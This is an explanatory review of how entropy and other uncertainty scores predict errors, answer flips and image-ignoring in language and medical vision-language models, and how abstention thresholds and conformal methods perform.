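Entropy in the reasoning text partly reflects how many directions the reasoning can take at that point. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) looked at the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each piece of reasoning and found many words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", which mark places where it can go several ways. The maximum entropy over the whole text will often fall on such a word, whether or not the final answer is right.

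One could also measure the entropy before the reasoning starts. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracked the probabilities that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave to the possible answers at each step. Runs that ended in a correct answer already had lower entropy at step zero. The paper uses entropy to decide how long a model should reason, but the entropy at step zero could also serve as an early warning of errors, and measuring it takes one forward pass. It would not detect mistakes that arise during the reasoning.

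### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a search engine, and reading the results. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty during a task predicts failure. It tested five models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, on three benchmarks of hard research questions, for 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

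Halfway through a run, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. At the end, the agent's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that it had to give at every step, had an average AUROC of 0.85. Token entropy did much worse. The highest token entropy in a run, one of the better token-based scores, averaged about 0.70 over the 15 combinations, with a range from 0.61 to 0.76. Stated confidence also comes from a single run and needs only a few extra tokens, so entropy had no clear computational advantage for these agents.

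Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of approach. An agent's confidence in an approach it later drops is a weak predictor of whether its final answer is right. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5. After the last change, the correlation between stated confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5.

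Stated confidence gave an earlier warning on programming tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents type commands that change files, its AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the model. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because earlier commands limit what they can do next. These results don't show that entropy would also work earlier on such tasks.

### Access to token probabilities

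Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute all these scores. With a commercial model, it depends on what the provider's API returns. Villani and colleagues obtained token log-probabilities from OpenAI's API for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, but note that some providers don't offer them. Li and colleagues used only open-weight models, saying that closed models don't provide token probabilities. The four OpenAI models are exceptions, but they are older models, so these results don't show what the newest ones return.

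An interface may also return only the most probable tokens. *Don't Blink* (2026) computes entropy from the top 20, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. On a yes/no question, this loses nothing as long as "Yes" and "No" are both among them. In a longer answer, the top 20 can miss much of the uncertainty. If one word has a probability of 90% and 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally, the full entropy is 1.02 nats, but the top 20 give only 0.02. A threshold set on full entropies would therefore not work on top-20 entropies.

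## Which failures leave entropy low?

Entropy is low whenever a model strongly favours one answer, whatever the reason. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about pleural effusion with a margin of 4. It may have recognised fluid on the X-ray, mistaken a shadow for fluid, or learned to answer "yes" to every question of this kind without using the image. In all three cases, the entropy is 0.09 nats and the answer will probably stay the same if the question is reworded.

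### Answers that don't change without the X-ray

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted a model's answers about chest X-rays by whether they stayed the same for every paraphrase of the question, and whether they changed when the researchers removed the X-ray and left only the text. They call an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same in both cases.

| PadChest questions | MedGemma, no adapter | MedGemma, adapter | LLaVA-Rad, no adapter |
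|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, changes without the image ("ideal") | 9.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Stable, same without the image ("dangerous") | 9.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% |
| Flips, changes without the image ("fragile") | 47.9% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| Flips, same without the image ("worst") | 33.8% | 18.0% | 0.8% |

These are shares of all questions. Of the stable answers alone, 95% were "dangerous" for the adapted MedGemma and 100% for LLaVA-Rad.

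Across all five models tested on PadChest, "dangerous" answers, which are stable under paraphrase but don't depend on the image, had lower average entropy than "fragile" ones, which depend on the image but flip. The researchers conclude that an entropy threshold would remove answers that depend on the image and let through answers that don't. But answers that flip tend to have high entropy, which could explain the difference. The comparison also mixes models, since unadapted MedGemma supplied 57% of the "fragile" answers and unadapted LLaVA-Rad a third of the "dangerous" ones. A better test would compare stable answers that use the image with stable answers that don't, within one model.

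### Did the models really ignore the image?

A model that uses the image can still give the same answer when the image is removed. For example, if the question's wording suggests "yes" and the X-ray also shows the finding, a model that reads the X-ray perfectly will answer "yes" with or without it.

On PadChest, the adapted MedGemma got about 98% of the answers right from the text alone. A model that guessed equally well without the X-ray and was always right with it would change only about 2% of its answers when the X-ray was removed, so nearly all its answers would count as "dangerous". Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than 50% "dangerous" answers, so their check would flag this model despite its perfect accuracy with the X-ray.

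Of the answers labelled "dangerous", 99.6% were correct for the adapted MedGemma and 82.5% for the unadapted LLaVA-Rad. Only six of the adapted MedGemma's 23 "ideal" answers were correct. On the other 17, the model guessed right without the image and answered wrongly with it.

The X-ray also changed LLaVA-Rad's probabilities, though rarely enough to change its answer. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between its probabilities with and without the X-ray was 0.26 nats, about the same as if the X-ray had raised the probability of "yes" from 65% to 95%. The divergence was below 0.01 nats for only 0.5% of the questions.

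On MIMIC-CXR, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, the "dangerous" shares were 58.2% for the adapted MedGemma and 65.4% for unadapted LLaVA-Rad. If a model read every X-ray correctly and guessed at chance without one, half its answers would stay the same when the X-ray was removed. Counting answers that flip under paraphrase, 65% and 79% stayed the same. This suggests the models rely somewhat on the text, although the tests had only 98 and 78 questions.

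Swapping the image gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced each X-ray with five random ones, "dangerous" answers stayed the same 78 to 97% of the time, compared with 26 to 77% for "ideal" ones. A "yes" to a question about a specific finding should often become a "no" on a random patient's X-ray, so this stability is harder to justify. Even so, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the finding in question. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of medical models that read an X-ray together with its written report, treats its own image swaps only as a measure of sensitivity to the swap.

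All these percentages also come from the pipeline used for the first version of the entropy study. If that pipeline gave the models badly converted images, the percentages may be poor evidence of how these models respond to properly converted ones.

### Why a second pass can find what the margin can't

FlipLens, from SAIL Lab, allows a cleaner test because the wording of its balanced questions doesn't hint at the answer. The margin predicted flips very well but detected answers that ignore the image at about chance level (AUROC 0.470 to 0.519). A second pass with another patient's X-ray detected those answers with an AUROC of 0.827 to 0.907.

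We can treat the margin as a sum of two parts, one from the question and one from the image. A margin of 3 could come entirely from the question or entirely from the image, and one forward pass gives only the total. If we swapped in another patient's X-ray, the margin would stay at 3 in the first case but would probably change a lot in the second.

Part of the second pass's advantage may come from how ignoring the image is defined, because the obvious way to test for it is to try other images. The result for the margin doesn't have this problem. A hospital would need at least two passes per question to get both warnings.

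*Consistent but Dangerous* also argues that making a model more consistent tends to make it ignore the image. Across ten combinations of model and archive, the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers had a correlation of −0.89. Some of this correlation follows from the definition of "dangerous", which excludes answers that flip. When the "dangerous" share is calculated among stable answers only, the correlation weakens to about −0.57, which could be chance with only ten points.

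A model can flip less often without using the image less. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan held MedGemma's formal-language feature at a fixed value during inference. This cut the flip rate by 31%, lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and made the model rely less on the text.

### Taking away the correct option

Fazla and colleagues deliberately produced confident errors. In multiple-choice questions about medical images, they replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. In a milder version, they added this option but kept the original correct one.

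Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but removing the correct answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. The table shows how accuracy and calibration changed, with the probability of the chosen option's token used as the model's confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, correct option removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
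| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | 32.3 | 38.7 |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 8.2% | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5% | 16.2% | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | 30.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 27.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 14.9% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 17.8% | 25.0 | 25.6 |
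| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 17.6% | 26.5 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | 15.6 | 12.1 |

If an overconfident model's accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by the same amount. For most of these models, the rise in ECE is close to the fall in accuracy. Average uncertainty changed by less than three points in 10 of the 12 models, but it rose by 5.5 points in Qwen2-VL-7B and fell by 28.3 in Molmo-7B.

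Softmax helps explain this, because it only compares the listed options, so removing the right answer can raise or lower entropy. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and the first is correct. If the researchers replace that option with "none" and the model gives "none" almost no probability, the other three rise to 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. The entropy falls from 0.77 to 0.53 nats, although the answer is now certain to be wrong. If the three remaining options had been equally likely, the entropy would have risen to 1.10 nats.

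The average also includes questions that the models got wrong before the correct option was removed, which were more than half of the total. On these questions, removing the correct option took away an alternative to the model's choice, which may have made the model more certain. This could hide some increase in uncertainty on the questions the model had first answered correctly.

The error-detection AUROC based on the chosen token's probability also fell in all 12 models, ending below 0.5 in eight. In those eight, wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, probably because the right answer was now "none", which the models rarely chose and seldom with high probability.

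### The original uncertainty still predicts which answers collapse

Fazla and colleagues then took only the questions that a model had first answered correctly and tested whether its uncertainty on the original question predicted which answers would become wrong. When they added "none" as an extra option, the chosen token's probability predicted the change with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.87 (median 0.81). When they removed the correct option, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.77 (median 0.67).

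The first result resembles flip prediction, since the correct answer is still available and the extra option shouldn't matter. For MedGemma-4B, entropy predicted fairly well which correct answers an extra option would overturn (AUROC 0.81), but it was only a weak warning of errors on the same questions (0.58). This is the best evidence so far that flip prediction can work in medical models without a consistency adapter, though adding an option isn't the same as paraphrasing a question.

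When the correct option is removed, the model should choose "none" rather than a wrong option. A model that was nearly certain of the removed answer should be more likely to reject the others, which would explain why low uncertainty helped. But in Molmo-7B, 97% of the correct answers became wrong, which left almost nothing to predict. Fazla and colleagues consider the signal too weak and inconsistent to rely on for individual answers.

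### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can make a confident error even when the correct option is available to it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested seven text models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after one of two short introductions. In one, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test that Bob only needed to pass, and the text included a few deliberate mistakes.

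Some answers became wrong even though the model had shown that it knew the right one. The researchers measured the model's certainty on these answers using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Predictive entropy, tested as a filter, also missed a notable share of wrong answers, but a smaller share than a measure based on how much sampled answers differed.

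Any imperfect detector would miss some errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 misses 22% of errors at the best threshold. Miss rates of 10 and 40% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.64. The 10 to 40% miss rates are therefore expected from detectors of ordinary quality and aren't by themselves evidence of a special kind of error.

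The better evidence is that the same questions produced confident errors under both introductions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by the first token's probability, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error under either introduction did so under both, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors. These errors are tied to particular questions, so asking again in another setting will often produce the same confident mistake.

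Instruction tuning made high-confidence errors more common. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors in the child setting had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. Gemma-2's confidence in its errors was no lower with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

These cases resemble paraphrase flips because the question stays the same and the answer changes. But the surrounding text also changes, and the Alice and Bob story could encourage a weaker answer. Simhi and colleagues also measured certainty on the wrong answer, with the introduction already in the prompt. A warning of flips would use the entropy of the original correct answer, which they didn't test.

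### High entropy without an error

The opposite mismatch, high entropy without an error, can occur when a question has several right answers. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert and a model gives ten correct answers a probability of 10% each, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, doesn't lower this entropy because a camel and a scorpion are different answers.

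Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured this with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had a single right answer. The second accepted any of several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third was the single-answer question with a detail removed, so that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. Human annotators checked the questions, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

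They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored each measure by how well it chose which answers to withhold. A score of 0 is as good as withholding answers at random, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the five models:

| Questions | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.593 | 0.589 |
| Several right answers | 0.405 | 0.429 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.445 | 0.444 |
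| All three kinds | 0.401 | 0.425 |

All 16 measures did worse whenever the set included anything but single-answer questions. Correct answers had higher uncertainty, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the decline, because the models were about as accurate on questions with several right answers as on those with one.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example of a false alarm. A question asked how many levels there were, and valid answers were 256, counting all levels, and 21, counting only those before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error.

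Ambiguous questions had the reverse effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually answered one interpretation, with less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues counted every such answer as an error because the user might have meant something else. An ambiguous question can therefore produce high or low entropy, depending on whether the model divides its probability between the interpretations or settles on one.

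This is also a problem for methods that look for ambiguity by comparing a model's answers to several versions of a question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in its output can make a question look more or less ambiguous than it is. It proposes listing the plausible interpretations directly, before the model answers. In medicine, *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) makes a similar case for measuring ambiguity separately, but stresses that the method must be fast enough to use while someone waits for an answer.

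Yes/no questions about X-rays avoid the problem of many right answers, but they can still be vague. "Is the heart enlarged?" has no clear answer when the heart is near the limit of normal size. One wording may suggest a stricter limit than another, so the model may change its answer without having misread the image. High entropy would be a reasonable warning here, but the remedy would be to ask a more precise question.

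## What does an abstention threshold buy?

Entropy only ranks answers from safer to riskier, so a hospital has to choose a threshold to act on it. The system then gives every answer with entropy below the threshold and abstains on the rest, passing them to a person or a second check. This is called selective classification, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970.

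### Coverage, risk and AURC

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks errors well, lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. To compute it, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sorts the answers from most to least confident, takes the error rate among the first answer, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. The six answers in the earlier AUROC example, sorted from lowest to highest entropy, are right, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, so the AURC is 0.13. A perfect order, with both wrong answers last, would give 0.09, and a random order would give 0.33 on average,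 the same as the overall error rate. The error rates "averaged over all levels of coverage" in earlier sections are AURCs.

Two methods with the same AURC can perform very differently at the one threshold a hospital uses. In the first version of the chest X-ray study, single-pass entropy and Monte Carlo dropout both had an AURC of 0.148. With risk limited to 5%, the model could answer 7.3% of the questions using single-pass entropy and 21.5% using dropout. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore recommended ten dropout passes where safety mattered more than speed.

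That difference depended on very few answers. At 20% coverage, the 173 most confident single-pass answers included nine errors, or 5.2%. With one fewer error, the single pass would have met the target at that coverage. Coverage at a strict target is therefore unstable on a test of this size.

### Answering 80% of the chest X-ray questions

In the revised version, the adapted MedGemma got 8.6% of the 861 PadChest questions wrong. When it answered only the 80% with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell to 3.3%, and the share of answers that flip under paraphrase fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. From these percentages we can work out what the threshold removed:

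| | All questions | Answered | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 861 | 689 | 172 |
| Wrong | 74 (8.6%) | 23 (3.3%) | 51 (30%) |
| Flip under paraphrase | 104 (12.1%) | 39 (5.7%) | 65 (38%) |

The flagged fifth of answers contains about 69% of the errors and 62% of the flips, while a random fifth would contain 20% of each. But about 70% of the flagged answers are right. Even if no flagged answer were both wrong and unstable, 56 of the 172 would be right and stable, and a radiologist would check them unnecessarily.

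The 12.1% matches the 104 questions that still flip after excluding rewordings that change the clinical operator or reverse the question. With all rewordings included, the figure is 13.2%. The results at 80% coverage therefore seem to describe the smaller set of flips.

With a 5% limit on risk, the model could answer 762 questions (88.5%), 38 of them incorrectly. The 99 flagged questions include the other 36 errors. Reducing coverage to 80% flags 73 more questions, of which only 15 are errors. That is about one in five, compared with about one in three of the first 99.

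Stricter thresholds may also stop reducing the flip rate. In the first version, the flip rate fell from 43.5% to 26.4% as coverage dropped from 100% to 40%, but it was still 26.4% among the most confident tenth of answers. No entropy threshold could have removed these confident flips without also removing nearly all the other answers.

### How strict should the threshold be?

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as zero, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The average score per question is then

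coverage × (1 − risk − t)

If t is 0.9, one error cancels out nine right answers. These are the scores for the PadChest results:

| One error cancels out | Answer everything | 88.5% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right answer (t = 0.5) | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| 9 right answers (t = 0.9) | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| 19 right answers (t = 0.95) | −0.036 | 0.000 | 0.014 |

When errors carry little penalty, abstaining only loses right answers. At t = 0.95, answering everything is worse than having no system. Going from 88.5% to 80% coverage gives up 58 right answers to avoid 15 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error cancels out about four or more right answers. This scoring gives abstentions no penalty, but they take up a radiologist's time, and counting that time would favour a laxer threshold.

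### The same AUROC with more false alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the share of false alarms does. Suppose an alarm catches 62% of the answers that flip and falsely flags 14% of the stable ones, as at 80% coverage on PadChest. For 1,000 questions this gives:

| | 13% flip | 2% flip |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip | 130 | 20 |
| Flips caught | 81 | 12 |
| False alarms | 122 | 137 |
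| Share of alarms that are false | 60% | 92% |

If the entropy distributions for flipping and stable answers are each the same in both cases, the AUROC is the same too. But in the second case, someone has to check 149 answers to find 12 that flip. Better ranking can't fully solve this, because if 2% of answers flip and the system flags 20% of all answers, at least 90% of the flags are false even with a perfect AUROC.

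Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore advise reading an AUROC together with the flip rate. Doing so matters most for models that almost always give the same answer.

### Does a threshold work at another hospital?

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether the threshold transfers by choosing it on a random half of the PadChest questions and applying it to the other half. Both halves come from the same hospital, scanners and question bank, so the test measures sampling error, the variation in the threshold that comes from choosing it on a limited number of questions. It can't show whether the threshold would work at a new hospital.

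A threshold set on one half of a test set usually gives close to the target abstention rate on the other half. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) split its test sets in half at random 20 times per run, and the abstention rate on the second half was on average within 1.2 percentage points of the target.

Risk targets are harder to meet when the data really changes. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested text models that choose from a list of options. They set thresholds for a 10% risk on one set of data and applied them to nine test sets that differed from it, with three training runs each. When the score was the top option's probability, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests, and its average risk was 16.0%. The larger Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in five.

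A score that also used entropy, the margin and the number of options exceeded the target in only five tests on the small model and three on the larger one. But the two scores ranked errors almost equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 on the small model. So a good ranking on each dataset doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for all of them. Saeed and colleagues suspect that the threshold on top probability failed because the number of options varied, from a handful to 77. Yes/no questions always have two options, but the accuracy at a given margin can still differ between hospitals.

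Abstaining when confidence is low can help much less on unfamiliar questions. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) measured the risk-coverage curve of BLIP, a small vision-language model. On familiar kinds of question, BLIP was almost always right once it abstained on the 40% where it was least confident. On questions that required outside knowledge or that people had written to fool such models, about 40% of its remaining answers were wrong even after it abstained on half the questions.

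Some thresholds do transfer between benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and used them on another. The trade-off between risk and coverage got worse, but risk stayed broadly in line with the targets.

Sadanandan and Behzadan advise each hospital to set its own threshold on local data. If the hospital only wants to limit how many answers its staff must check, it needs no labels. It can collect the entropies of a few hundred questions and flag the highest fifth. To limit the error rate, it also needs to know which of those answers are right.

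Even with labels, some risk targets may be unattainable. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose the loosest threshold that met a target on labelled data, then measured the risk on new questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, confident errors prevented entropy-based scores from reducing the risk to 15% unless the model abstained on nearly all questions. Adding a classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict correctness lowered the minimum achievable risk and still took only one forward pass. Phillips and colleagues conclude that a strong AUROC doesn't imply reliable abstention at strict targets.

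### What temperature scaling can do

Temperature scaling divides all margins by a constant, chosen to maximize the average log-probability of the right answers to a set of labelled questions. On PadChest, it cut the adapted MedGemma's ECE from 11.1% to 3.6%.

A rule that flags the most uncertain fifth of yes/no answers will flag the same questions after scaling. Scaling can change which questions are flagged if the hospital sets the threshold as a probability. For example, a rule to answer only at 90% or above requires a margin of at least 2.2. If the fitted constant is 0.5, scaling doubles every margin, so an original margin of 1.1 is enough.

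If the scaled probabilities are accurate, a hospital can choose this cutoff directly from how serious an error would be. At t = 0.9, an answer has a positive expected score exactly when its probability of being right is above 90%. Such a cutoff limits the risk of each answer, whereas a 5% target limits only the average risk. On PadChest, the answers added by raising coverage from 80% to 88.5% were wrong about a fifth of the time, even though the average risk at 88.5% coverage was within the 5% limit.

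Temperature scaling guarantees neither kind of limit. It fits a single number, so the probabilities can still be wrong for certain findings or patients. Pooling answers scaled with different temperatures can also change how they rank against each other. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each of five splits of its data, and warns that the AURC of the pooled answers can differ appreciably from the average AURC of the five splits. Hospitals would face the same problem if each fitted its own temperature and they shared one review queue.

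### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled questions to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They don't require accurate probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for instance, uses the uncertainty score only for ranking and calibrates the threshold separately. However, the labelled questions and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Random samples of questions from one hospital over the same period would qualify.

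The methods guarantee different things, which are easy to confuse:

| Method | Guarantee with a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | A set of possible answers includes the right one at least 95% of the time |
| Conformal risk control | On average, the system answers wrongly on at most 5% of all questions |
| Learn-then-Test | With a chosen confidence, such as 90%, at most 5% of the answers given are wrong |

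**Split conformal prediction** returns a set containing "yes", "no" or both. A system could answer when the set has one member and abstain when it has two. In the first version of the chest X-ray study, 95.2% of the sets included the right answer, just above the 95% target, and 44.1% had one member. The rest had both members, so they always included the right answer. The 4.8% of sets that missed it must therefore all have been single answers, so about 11% of the answers given would have been wrong. The 95% guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the single answers a doctor would see. Saeed and colleagues found the same problem with a similar rule, which had an average risk of 24.5% on their smaller model against a 10% target.

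**Conformal risk control** can limit how often the system both answers and is wrong. Under the theorem in *CARE* (2026), adding 1 to the total loss on n labelled questions and dividing by n + 1 must give a result no higher than the limit. With 129 labelled questions and a 5% limit, the system can give at most five wrong answers, because (5 + 1)/130 is 4.6% and (6 + 1)/130 is 5.4%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that this limits a joint probability. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong has a joint error rate of 4%, which is within the 5% limit.

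**Learn-then-Test** can limit the risk among the answers given, which is what a hospital would normally want. Saeed and colleagues tried thresholds from strict to lax on labelled data and stopped when the upper confidence limit on the risk exceeded the target. Showing with 90% confidence that the risk is below 5% takes 45 answered questions if no answer is wrong. If 3.3% are wrong, as on PadChest at 80% coverage, it takes about 350 answered questions, or roughly 440 labelled questions in total. With a 5% target, Saeed and colleagues could not certify any threshold in most of their runs, so the system abstained on every question in those runs.

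No method can avoid abstaining if the model makes too many errors. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that a method which works for any distribution must abstain on at least

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

of the questions. For an error rate of 8.6% and a target of 5%, that is 3.8%, which is what a detector that flagged only errors would need. Entropy needed 11.5% on PadChest, three times as much.

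None of these guarantees holds at a hospital whose data differ from the labelled questions in unknown ways. Saeed and colleagues say no such guarantee is possible and report only how often their thresholds failed.

### Asking the question again in other words

Instead of using entropy, the system could ask a reworded version of every question and abstain when the two answers differ. This doubles the number of runs and requires a rewording that keeps the meaning, but every disagreement is a real flip, whereas entropy only predicts flips.

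Testing one extra wording misses many unstable answers. If only one of five rewordings flips an answer, a randomly chosen rewording has a 20% chance of being the one that does. On PadChest, the entropy threshold at 80% coverage flagged 62% of the questions that flip. A single rewording would match that only if those questions flipped on about three in five of their rewordings on average. But it would send fewer cases to a radiologist, at most the 12.1% that flip, compared with 20% for the threshold.

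A hospital could also reword and rerun only the flagged questions. That would take an average of 1.2 runs per question instead of two, and the answer could flip for 38% of the rechecked questions, compared with 5.7% of the unflagged ones. But the hospital couldn't safely release a flagged answer just because the second one agreed, since the model can give the same wrong answer both times.

Asking more rewordings of a question can reveal errors that the model's probabilities don't reveal. Yang and colleagues asked three older models ten rewordings of each multiple-choice question and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. This measure had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the original question's probabilities in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.847.

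This improvement usually came with lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues used the most common answer across the rewordings, which was less accurate than the original answer in eight of the nine combinations. Rewording improved the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities and so penalises both wrong answers and poor calibration, in only two of the nine. They also reported the rewording style that worked best for each combination, which favours their method.

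Khan and Fu kept the original answer and used up to five rewordings of the question only to decide whether to trust it. Answers that stayed the same more often were more accurate, although many of the generated questions weren't true rewordings. Consistency also ranked the questions differently from confidence, and it sometimes revealed wrong answers that BLIP had given with high confidence. Rewording can therefore provide information that a single pass doesn't, at least in older and smaller models.

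Rewording the question can't expose a model that gives the same answer whatever the X-ray shows. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the models that changed their answers least when the question was reworded also gave the most answers that stayed the same without the image. Asking a reworded question would not have flagged most of those answers. A hospital that can run the model only one extra time may therefore gain more by swapping the X-ray than by rewording the question.
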